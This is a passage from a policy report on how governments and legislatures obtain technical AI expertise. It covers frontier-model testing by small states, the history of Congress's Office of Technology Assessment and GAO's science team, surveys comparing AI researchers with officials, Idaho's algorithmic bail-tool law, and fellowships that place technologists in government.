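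Anton Leicht, an analyst whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, also thinks countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI. His reason is that these countries cannot bind American developers, and that the US government would resist any treaty meant to do so.

The case for frontier expertise is that some dangers arise in the model itself and cross borders easily. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Developers largely determine whether a model can produce them through their choice of training data and safeguards, and the images can then appear in any country. Cyberattacks are similar, since a power company can be attacked with a model that nobody in its country has bought. Japan's government had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when it drafted changes to its national AI plan in June 2026, according to Adnkronos'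 *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026).

Testing such a model itself would not give the government power over its developer. Of the 11 evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues found, only the EU's AI Office can act on its results. But a government can use what it learns to warn its banks and hospitals, and it can refuse to buy the model. Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI requires testing before release and another check after a major update to the model. Purchasing rules like these give even a country with no AI law some influence as a customer.

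Whether a small state should test frontier models depends mostly on what else its few experts could do. Suppose it has ten experts, and a thorough test of a frontier model takes all of them six weeks. They could test about seven models a year and do nothing else, and UK AISI would probably have tested most of those already, with better access. If eight of the ten worked on local systems instead, they could form two teams and complete ten evaluations a year of software that nobody else will check.

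The other two could follow frontier research, take part in the network and explain foreign test results to ministers. Without them, the government would not know when a British or American finding mattered to it. They could also test how new models behave in the country's own languages, one piece of frontier work that larger institutes are badly placed to do.

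## Technical advice inside legislatures

Ministers can ask the government's own specialists what a model test means. Legislators can ask them too, but those specialists work for the government that legislators are supposed to check. How much this matters depends largely on who writes the laws.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In most parliamentary systems, ministers bring forward the main bills after civil servants have worked out the details. The US Congress has to do more of this work itself. Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, regards AI as the latest version of the old problem of making a legislature of amateurs more professional. He doesn't mean this as an insult, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, since voters choose legislators to represent different communities, not for their expertise. In U.S.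 Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Representative Sean Casten says he is confident about judging energy technologies, but not cybersecurity or gene drives.

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took expert advice on programmes from the same scientists who had thought them up and would spend the money. Keiper (2005) adds in *Science and Congress* that growing mistrust of the White House, including over Vietnam, finally persuaded Congress to act.

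Congress relies less on the government's experts when it has political reasons to distrust them. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) covers 755,540 witnesses who testified to congressional committees between 1960 and 2018. When the president's opponents controlled the House, the share of witnesses from federal agencies was 2.6 percentage points lower, and the share from think tanks and universities, which averaged 9.3 per cent, was about two points higher.

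### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. Most of what is known about the OTA's rules comes from *The Office of Technology Assessment*, by the Congressional Research Service.

A committee chair, the board, or OTA's director in consultation with the board could request a study, but an ordinary member could not. OTA's staff then defined the question, hired contractors and set up a panel of experts and interested groups with opposing views. After outside experts reviewed the work, OTA published a report that set out Congress's options without recommending any. The process could take 18 months or more.

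OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 for the agency's last decade, so the agency relied heavily on contractors. Its final annual budget was about $22 million.

The Office of Technology Assessment took years to earn both parties' trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) credits the recovery to the board, which stopped choosing staff and panels, and to John Gibbons, who became director in 1979 and kept out of party disputes.

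Even so, OTA could not avoid controversy over missile defence, a favourite project of President Reagan's. In 1984 the Pentagon asked it to withdraw a paper on the subject. Three reviewers chosen by Gibbons advised against withdrawing it, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in general but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the programme. Rush Holt, a former Democratic congressman, later said that OTA had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. An adviser who told Congress that a leading AI company's safeguards didn't work could expect a similar argument.

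### Why Congress closed it

Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 and wanted to shrink government, starting with Congress's own agencies. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, argued that OTA duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service and GAO. He admitted that OTA had "done a good job". An attempt to save most of its staff by moving them to the Research Service failed, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

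Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) blames "a political grudge" for the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists thinks OTA closed because too few members used it. The request numbers support her: between 1990 and 1995, the House committees on energy and commerce and on science asked for 55 reports, while the small business committee asked for one. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, cited in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), noted that OTA had a less formal role in policymaking than its sister agencies. Congress can pass a technology bill without a technology assessment more easily than it can pass a budget without budget estimates. Because most members could do without OTA, it was more vulnerable to a grudge.

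### What Congress has instead

During the closure debate, Senator Daniel Inouye objected that GAO was an organisation of "auditors and accountants, not scientists". GAO has since hired scientists. It published its first technology assessment in 2002 and set up a separate science and technology team in 2019 with 49 staff. Transformer puts the team at more than 100. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 staff for 2025, including 42 with PhDs.

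The team works much faster than OTA did. It usually writes its two-page briefings in three months, and it once commented on a draft AI bill in less than 24 hours. In 2023 and 2024, GAO's experts advised on 17 draft bills and spent six months helping one committee's staff with several important AI bills.

Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. One reason to agree is that few of its staff may know much about frontier AI. GAO's examples of their expertise are microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering, and the lab that provides hands-on AI skills has 15 people. The team also has no board of legislators to give both parties a stake in its work. GAO believes it has largely closed the gaps that outside reviewers found in 2019, but it is judging its own performance.

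GAO's science team may also have stopped growing. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, GAO's acting head, Brown (2026), told senators that even with the increase GAO requested, its total workforce would be 10.2 per cent smaller than at the end of fiscal 2024. Brown gave no figure for the science team.

Committees have fewer staff to use such advice. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) cites a finding that House committees had lost half their employees since 1985 and Senate committees a fifth. Members' personal offices have been spending more time answering constituents. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

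Companies are eager to give legislators technical advice. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them. Much of that had nothing to do with AI, but the total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's last budget in today's money. Company briefings can be accurate and still leave things out. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which knows a great deal about chips but makes its money selling them. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) reports that AI companies' lobbyists have also been circulating draft bills.

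Think tanks and universities offer training, and privately funded fellows work in some congressional offices. Kosar welcomes the fellows but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself.

### Should Congress revive OTA?

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Similar bills have failed before, and this one had about two months to pass (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). The table compares the three bodies.

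| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Up to 143, plus contractors | About $22 million at closure | Often 18 months or more for a full report |
| GAO's science team | 175 (projected for 2025) | No separate figure | A day for urgent advice, three months for a short briefing |
| Proposed office | Not set | Not set; supporters' latest request was $6 million | Two weeks to answer a question |

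The old complaint that OTA was too slow applies more strongly to AI than to most of the subjects OTA studied. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that OTA's reports too often came out well after Congress had decided. An 18-month study of frontier models begun in June 2025 would have appeared in December 2026, after developers had replaced every model in it. The bill's two-week deadline addresses this, but an office that spent all its time on urgent questions would do much the same job as GAO's team.

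A small office would cost little but might not achieve much. OTA's final budget is worth about $45 million today and supported about 190 jobs, including contractors. At that rate, $6 million would pay for about 25 people to cover every technology from AI to fusion. Zach Graves, who argued for reviving OTA in 2018, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is a tiny share of federal spending, but Kosar notes that many voters already think Congress has too many staff.

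Partisanship is hard to guard against. A board balanced between the parties couldn't stop Republicans in the 1980s from seeing bias in the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, and AI policy now divides members within both parties. The Government Accountability Office has long served both parties, which is a good reason to enlarge its team rather than create a new office. A new one would have to win trust while answering its first difficult questions, and it might depend on scientists who stay a year or less.

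A new office could help with long and complicated bills. The draft Great American AI Act is nearly 270 pages long. At ten pages an hour, reading it would take about 27 hours, not counting the time needed to check its technical claims. Few congressional offices can spare a technically literate person for that long.

### State legislatures

By June 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, about 28 per state. If a technical adviser needed two days for each, the average state would need 56 days of advice. One person could do that in a year, but many state legislatures meet for only a few months, so the work would fall within those months. Many bills are copies of others or never reach a vote, which would reduce the work.

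The number of technically literate staff in these legislatures is much harder to establish. California's full-time legislature is better equipped than most. Its committees employ consultants who write an analysis of each bill, and their analyses of SB 53 explained its changing definitions to Assembly members. The California Council on Science and Technology, a non-profit founded at the legislature's request, also places scientists in legislative offices for a year at a time.

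Even California went outside the legislature for advice on frontier AI. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics to propose a better approach. Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 the following summer to reflect their recommendations. A state with a part-time legislature and no large AI research community would find this hard to copy, and would be more likely to borrow wording from California or from a company.

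### Germany and Britain

Technology-assessment offices don't have to be as slow as OTA was. Germany kept its parliamentary office, which researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have run for the Bundestag since 1990. The office published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, within six months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Because it was permanent, it could start work at once instead of first having to find experts.

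However, an early study gave the Bundestag little power over the rules, because the EU was already negotiating the AI Act and national parliaments do not vote on EU regulations. The study could help German legislators question their government's position, but not write their own law on the same subject.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, serves both houses of Parliament and is best known for briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review. These are closer to GAO's two-page briefings than to OTA's long reports, and suit members who mostly question ministers and amend the government's bills. The researchers who test frontier models work at UK AISI, which is part of the government. Ministers could get their help in drafting an AI bill, while MPs would have to scrutinise it with far less technical support. Congress created OTA in response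 to a more severe version of this problem.

### Did the advice change laws?

In-house advice has clearly informed legislators, but there is little proof that it changed the laws they passed. The best study of OTA's influence, by Ban and colleagues, compares House committees' witnesses before and after OTA closed. It contrasts the two committees that had used OTA most, which the closure was expected to affect most, with the rest. The share of the two committees' witnesses who came from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24 per cent relative to the other committees, rather than rising to make up for the loss of OTA. Researchers had made up about 7.3 per cent of witnesses before the closure, so the drop was nearly two percentage points.

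This suggests that in-house experts help a committee find and use outside ones. A legislature without in-house experts may therefore lose outside expertise as well as the reports its own experts would have written. But the comparison covers only two committees, and Congress cut staff on every committee at the same time, which may have done more damage where the subjects were technical. The study also measured who testified, not what Congress passed.

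The Congressional Research Service notes that many people thought OTA's reports had helped shape laws on energy, health and the environment. Others thought most of the reports ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust", as Senator Jim Sasser said in 1979 when relaying his colleagues' complaints. OTA never recommended a policy, so it would be difficult to show that a law followed its advice.

GAO has clearer results, though mostly from its audits, which do make recommendations. Brown told senators that more than 30 provisions in the fiscal 2026 spending bills drew on GAO's findings. GAO was asking for money at the time, and the examples Brown gave from other laws were about matters such as Medicaid payments and shipbuilding, not frontier AI. If GAO has affected AI law, it was most likely through its help with the 17 draft bills, but it has not published which clauses its experts changed. Comparing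 the drafts before and after the experts commented would show whether a few technically literate advisers can improve a law.

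## How machine-learning researchers and policy professionals differ: surveys and experiments

A common explanation for bad technology law is that the people drafting it often misunderstand the experts who advise them. On this account, machine-learning researchers and policy professionals differ so much in how they define terms, weigh evidence and handle uncertainty, and in the timescales they work on, that much of what the researchers know never reaches the law. If this is right, a government could hire as many experts as it wanted and still write poor rules.

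### The two-communities theory

In 1979 the American social scientist Nathan Caplan argued that researchers and policymakers form "two communities" with different values, rewards and languages. He described policymakers as "action-oriented, practical persons concerned with obvious and immediate issues" (quoted in Newman, Cherney and Head, *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, 2015), while he thought social scientists cared more about pure science. He thought this difference in culture was the main reason governments made so little use of research.

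The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) found "a crude truth" in the theory. Researchers tend to state their findings as probabilities and add complications, while politicians want a simple lesson they can act on. But the theory identifies many obstacles on both sides and offers no way to tell which matter most. It is also hard to tell whether officials have used a piece of research, because research more often changes how they think about a problem over many years than settles a particular decision.

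Newman and colleagues tested the theory by surveying 2,084 Australian public servants between November 2011 and March 2013 and holding 126 long interviews. Of those surveyed, 61 per cent had drawn on academic research in a document they wrote during the previous year, but only 28 per cent always or usually adapted research findings to inform policy decisions. The answers were spread across the whole scale, whereas nearly all officials should have reported little use of research if they lived in a separate community. Managers often chose who received the survey, and the respondents worked in fields such as housing and education, so the percentages may not hold for officials who regulate technology.

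The theory also treats politicians and civil servants as one group. In the interviews, Newman and colleagues counted 120 remarks that politics overrides evidence, compared with 86 about attitudes that divide academics from policymakers and 50 about time and money. One education official said the government first picks a policy and then looks for research to support it. The most frequent complaint was therefore about politicians, not academics, and better communication with researchers would not have solved it.

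The most common criticism of academics was that they take too long. A former senior official imagined asking them how to improve hospitals and being told the answer would take two years: "Well who gives a damn, basically."

With frontier AI, policy often lags behind research instead. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, long after developers had replaced the models that the first drafters knew. Faster research would not have helped much. A law whose technical details officials can revise every year, as California's SB 53 encourages, addresses this delay better.

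### How researchers and policy documents define AI

Definitions of AI are the easiest part of the claim to check because both groups write them down. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) surveyed AI researchers in May and July 2019 and compared their answers with 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019. They sorted the definitions using a scheme from a standard textbook. Some definitions compare machines with people, for example by whether a machine can do things that require intelligence in people. Others consider only whether a machine reasons correctly or achieves its goal.

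In the first survey, 18 of the 98 researchers wrote their own definition of AI, and 13 of those definitions described correct reasoning or achieving a goal. In the second survey, 65 per cent of 86 researchers chose a definition of this type as the best. In the policy documents, by contrast, 57 per cent of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 28 per cent of the researchers' definitions and 62 per cent of those in the documents. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

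How a law defines AI can decide which systems it covers. Four-fifths of the researchers agreed that automatic licence-plate readers are AI, but earlier research on city technology policy had found that government employees did not consider them AI. If a city had to list every AI system it used and its staff took AI to mean a machine that thinks like a person, they would probably leave out the plate readers.

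The evidence for a cultural divide is weaker than these percentages suggest. Eighteen definitions is a small number, and the two people who classified them initially agreed on only 56 per cent. Companies and campaign groups wrote some of the policy documents, so the study did not compare researchers with officials alone. Even the examples in the second survey do not fit the divide. One of the two examples that compared machines with humans came from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and the example about achieving goals came from the European Commission.

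Lawmakers' definitions of AI have since moved closer to those of researchers. Krafft and colleagues recommended an OECD definition, which describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The EU AI Act closely follows a later version of that definition.

### What each group believes about AI

Researchers and officials can use different words and still hold similar beliefs. Few surveys put the same questions to both groups, so most comparisons must combine separate surveys.

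O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the largest survey of AI researchers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Of these researchers, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in a 2023 survey. Asked for their greatest worry, 11 per cent of the researchers named malicious use, 10 per cent misuse and 9 per cent misinformation. Only 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence.

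American local officials were more pessimistic about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. In the second survey, 55 per cent expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative and 22 per cent expected it to be positive. A year earlier, opinion had been almost evenly split. Support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Just over half of the officials said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI.

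The two surveys covered different years and asked about different periods, and the researchers came from 92 countries, so the surveys cannot show that officials are more pessimistic than researchers because they know less. Most of the local officials also did not expect to deal with AI soon, so they are a poor guide to the views of people who work on AI policy every day. The two groups may agree more about regulation than about risk. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

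Surveys of policy staff often ask about different matters. In early 2026, 57 per cent of the congressional aides who answered one survey wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules, with almost identical support in both parties, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. Machine-learning researchers have no special expertise on who should regulate AI, which is a question about powers and politics.

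Survey results can depend more on how a question is worded than on who answers it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 per cent of the 2,778 AI researchers in a 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a greater than one in ten chance of a catastrophic outcome. This can be consistent with the 3 per cent in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, because a researcher might see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. A legislator who saw only one of these figures would get a distorted idea of what researchers think.

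The results may also depend on who replies. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey, speculated in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract more junior people and people keen to have their voices heard. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of under 8 per cent, so it could have a similar problem.

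The closest thing to a direct test of whether these professions differ is a panel of 339 experts who have answered regular surveys since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy professionals for the same forecasts. One was the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist by 2030, for which the median answer was 18 per cent. Differences between the professions were small and rarely statistically significant.

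The panel's questions define their terms carefully, so researchers and policy professionals are less likely to interpret them differently, and the two groups give similar answers. This counts against the idea that they see AI in fundamentally different ways. Misunderstandings between them may come more from vague questions than from conflicting beliefs. However, the panel's policy professionals are prominent specialists, and an ordinary ministry official might answer differently. The groups could also agree about what AI will do but disagree about what a government should do about it.

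Even carefully worded questions can cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers noticed that it had presented one result as a prediction of the pace of AI progress in 2030. The panellists had instead predicted how the panel itself would describe that pace. Forecasting specialists made this mistake, so a busy aide reading a summary could easily make it too.

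### An experiment with state legislators

Technical advisers often hear that politicians respond to stories rather than data. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested this with an AI think tank by emailing more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

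According to a summary on The Living Library, the subjects of the stories included growing competition between the United States and China, and Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in each office clicked on a fact sheet or story, and whether they registered for a webinar and attended it. They had published their study plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

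Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the two were equally effective. The percentages are relative increases, so the number of extra offices that engaged depends on the control group's rate. If 10 per cent of the control group had engaged, the rates would be 12.8 per cent for expert information and 13.4 per cent for stories. With about 2,430 offices in each group, that is a difference of about 15 offices.

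The ethical and competitive versions of the emails also did equally well. Offices engaged more with both stories and expert information in states with more professional legislatures (those with more staff, pay and time). They also engaged more in states with less previous experience of AI policy.

Legislators' offices were about as willing to open technical material as a story. This doesn't fit a simple version of the two-communities theory, in which expert language puts politicians off. An adviser who prefers to lead with evidence therefore loses little by doing so, at least when trying to get someone's attention.

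Clicks and webinar attendance don't show whether the offices understood what they opened or went on to write better bills. The story of Williams's arrest shows that facial recognition can fail, but not whether it fails in one search in ten or one in 10,000, which a legislator deciding whether to ban the software needs to know. An adviser might use the story to get a meeting and then explain the error rate, but the experiment did not test that combination. The emails also went out before ChatGPT, when a message about AI was more of a novelty.

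### What "free of bias" and "transparent" meant in Idaho

In 2019 Idaho became the first American state to pass a law on algorithms that help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that these tools were "free of bias", but its main demand changed before it passed, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff.

To test for this, a researcher would first have to ask which kind of bias the legislators meant. Suppose a tool flags defendants likely to miss their court date, and a court uses it on 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups.

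| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would miss court | 500 | 400 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who would miss court | 375 | 225 |
| Flagged people who would attend | 125 | 75 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| Share of those who would attend whom the tool flags | 25% | 12.5% |

The tool is unbiased in the sense that a flag is equally reliable for both groups. But it is biased in another sense, because among people who would have come to court, members of group A are twice as likely to be flagged and perhaps spend months in jail. Better engineering can't fully resolve this conflict, because when two groups miss court at different rates, no imperfect tool can make its flags equally reliable for both and also wrongly flag and wrongly clear people equally often in both.

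A statute has to specify a measure of bias, a limit, who does the checking and the consequence for failing. It could require, for example, that the rate of wrong flags differ between groups by no more than five percentage points in a yearly test. The tool in the table would fail, because its rates differ by 12.5 points. Under a statute that required tools to be "free of bias", which sounds stricter, a vendor could pass by choosing the measure that suited its product, and a judge would have no basis for calling that choice wrong.

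Idaho's legislators struggled with the phrase, partly because nobody could agree on how to prove that a tool complied. Some opponents also denied that the tools were biased. The sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, shifted to arguing for transparency, and the legislature removed the requirement on bias. The final law, which passed unanimously, opened the tools' documents and data to the public, with no exception for trade secrets.

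"Transparent" also means different things to the two groups. Under the Idaho law, a tool is transparent if the public can inspect its records, and an official can quickly check whether they can. Machine-learning researchers often call a system transparent only if a person can work out how it reached a particular result. To test an explanation, they might change the factor that supposedly decided the result and see whether the result changes as predicted.

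For a simple scoring tool, the two meanings are nearly the same. If the tool adds two points for an earlier missed court date and one for having no job, anyone who reads the documents can work out a defendant's score. Chaney wanted people to be able to see how much each factor counted, and publication would achieve that. But the vendor of a neural network with a billion weights could publish them all and fully comply with the law, and researchers could still be unable to explain why the network had flagged a particular person.

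Legislators could also mistakenly treat transparency as a substitute for fairness. The published scoring rules would look the same whether the tool wrongly flagged 25 per cent of one group or 5 per cent. To calculate the error rates, a researcher would need records of whom the tool flagged and who came to court. One of the bill's supporters told a committee that it could leave the study of racial bias to academics once the tools were open. That is reasonable only if the law also gives academics those records.

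### Culture, interests or real uncertainty?

Culture explains little of what happened in Idaho. Jeff Clayton, a prominent supporter of the bill, ran the American Bail Coalition, which represents an industry whose business the tools threatened. A representative of defence lawyers opposed the bill because he thought the existing bail system was unfair and the bill would delay reform. Both sides had reasons to favour a particular meaning of "bias" that had nothing to do with how well they understood algorithms.

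Legislators may also prefer a vague term. Jacobson and colleagues found that, across four state laws, general goals such as transparency attracted both parties, while specific ones such as preventing racial discrimination tended to split them. Even if a technically literate adviser had pointed out that "transparent" was ambiguous, the legislators might have kept the word because of its ambiguity.

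Party also affects whom legislators listen to. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Republicans ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, though, members of both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on average. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. Only about 2 per cent of those invited took part, so these figures are rough. If they are approximately right, some legislators see a shortage of government experts as less of a problem than others do.

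Researchers' opinions on AI risk vary with the kind of work they do. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 1.6 for safety researchers, 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. All of them had technical training, so a divide between technical and political cultures cannot explain the difference. The difference doesn't prove that employers shape opinions, because people who fear catastrophe are more likely to choose safety work. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

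Field's survey is more useful as evidence that machine-learning researchers aren't interchangeable. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew least about such concepts were the least concerned. They may have been unconcerned because they hadn't studied the arguments, or they may not have studied the arguments because they found them implausible. Either way, an excellent machine-learning researcher hired by a ministry may not know the literature on AI safety.

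The leaders of AI companies might have predicted much faster progress than most of Murphy's panel because bold forecasts help a company raise money. But they also see models that outsiders do not. In the spring of 2026, the panel expected AI to have a greater impact than it had predicted nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. So at least some of the earlier gap may have come from the experts being too cautious.

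Much of the disagreement reflects real uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues estimated that differences between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49 per cent. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter expected less than 10 per cent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive.

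A minister could fully understand two of these experts and still get opposite answers from them. For forecasts, this uncertainty seems to matter far more than profession. The two-communities theory better explains differences between researchers and officials in vocabulary and deadlines. Politics largely determines what happens to advice after officials have understood it. An adviser can help with the uncertainty by explaining what evidence would settle the dispute and which policies would make sense under either answer.

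### Training courses, mixed teams and people who have done both jobs

Short courses are the most direct way to correct misunderstood terms. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration, and Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI holds a yearly boot camp for congressional staff. Transformer says such programmes aim to give staff enough technical literacy to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. A few days' teaching can realistically achieve this, since an aide can learn in an afternoon that "free of bias" has to be defined by some measure, though not how to run a model evaluation.

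Nobody knows whether the courses lead to better laws. Organisers could find out fairly cheaply when a course has more applicants than places. If 100 aides applied for 50 places, they could choose by lottery and, six months later, ask all 100 to review the same flawed draft clause. If 30 of the trained aides spotted the flaw and only 15 of the others did, the course would have been worth running. Organisers could not learn this by counting applicants or asking participants whether they enjoyed the course.

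It also matters who does the teaching. The foundation co-sponsors a second programme, for more senior policymakers, which includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Participants can learn a lot from the people who build the models, but these companies have a stake in the rules. A course with such visits would benefit from a follow-up session run by the companies' critics.

Training people to use AI tools serves a different purpose. Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, notes that written guidance alone does not always make congressional staff confident users. But an aide who confidently uses a chatbot every day may still not know what a safety test of it shows.

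Mixed teams could catch misunderstandings before they end up in law. A former Australian official told Newman and colleagues that governments should bring academics in early, explain the likely options and keep talking to them, instead of commissioning a study and waiting for it. In Idaho, a statistician working with the drafter might have asked which kind of bias the bill meant before it was introduced. The AI Office's case teams, which combine lawyers and technology specialists, should have similar advantages, but they are too new for their results to be judged.

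Two Colorado laws offer weak evidence that independent experts help bills win support from both parties. In 2021 the legislature debated the use of AI to set insurance prices. Insurers testified against the bill, and civil-rights and consumer groups testified for it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, academics were the largest group of witnesses on a bill about facial recognition, which attracted more Republican votes even though it imposed firmer rules. Jacobson and colleagues see this as a sign of academics' influence across parties. But the bills dealt with different subjects and threatened different businesses, so the academics' testimony may not explain the extra Republican votes.

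Newman and colleagues put most of their hope in "knowledge brokers", people who understand both research and government. Kiri Wagstaff, for example, worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022, applying machine learning to space exploration, and then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. In February 2026 Wagstaff returned to the laboratory to teach researchers about Congress in the talk *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026). Fellowships are one way to give more people this experience.

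Some brokers already hold elected office. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) cites earlier findings that state legislators with degrees in science or engineering are trusted sources of scientific information for their colleagues. Their colleagues already know them and can ask them questions informally, which gives them an advantage over outside experts. But a legislator trained as a chemist may know little about machine learning, and colleagues who trust the chemist on vaccines may not realize this. Even a former machine-learning researcher would have to work hard to stay current, since someone who left the field in 2022 may never have worked on the kind of model that legislators are now trying to regulate.

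## What fellowships that place technologists in government have achieved

Placement fellowships put people with technical knowledge in government offices, usually for about a year, in the hope that some will stay. Wagstaff, for example, was a fellow in the Senate. A non-profit often pays the fellow's salary, so the office gets an adviser for free. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets American non-profits do this in Congress and the federal agencies, according to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023).

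### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, runs a fellowship for people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces its call for the 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, take a short paid work test, and have interviews and reference checks. Those selected train part-time and remotely from January to March, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

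In April and May, fellows approach the offices where they would like to work. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but each office decides whom to take. Most fellows start in the summer, about ten months after the application deadline. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) cites an average of 98 days for federal agencies to hire someone, so Horizon's route is easier to navigate than the ordinary one but not quicker. In July 2026 Horizon also advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced people in executive offices as soon as possible (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*).

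During the placement, Horizon pays the fellow and the host directs the work. The base salary for 2027 is $78,000 for junior fellows (who can work only at think tanks), $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that a fellowship that pays too much attracts people who won't accept a government salary afterwards. Most fellows earned $105,000 at the time. The Rapid Response Fellowship seems to put speed ahead of this concern. Its senior fellows start at $250,000, well above the $197,200 that CAISI offered its best-paid frontier testers, so many would have to take a pay cut to stay in government.

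TechCongress, another non-profit, places technologists only in Congress. Early-career fellows serve for 10 months and mid-career fellows for 12, according to TechCongress' *About Us*. In recent years it has placed equal numbers in Republican and Democratic offices.

### Backgrounds, placements and later jobs

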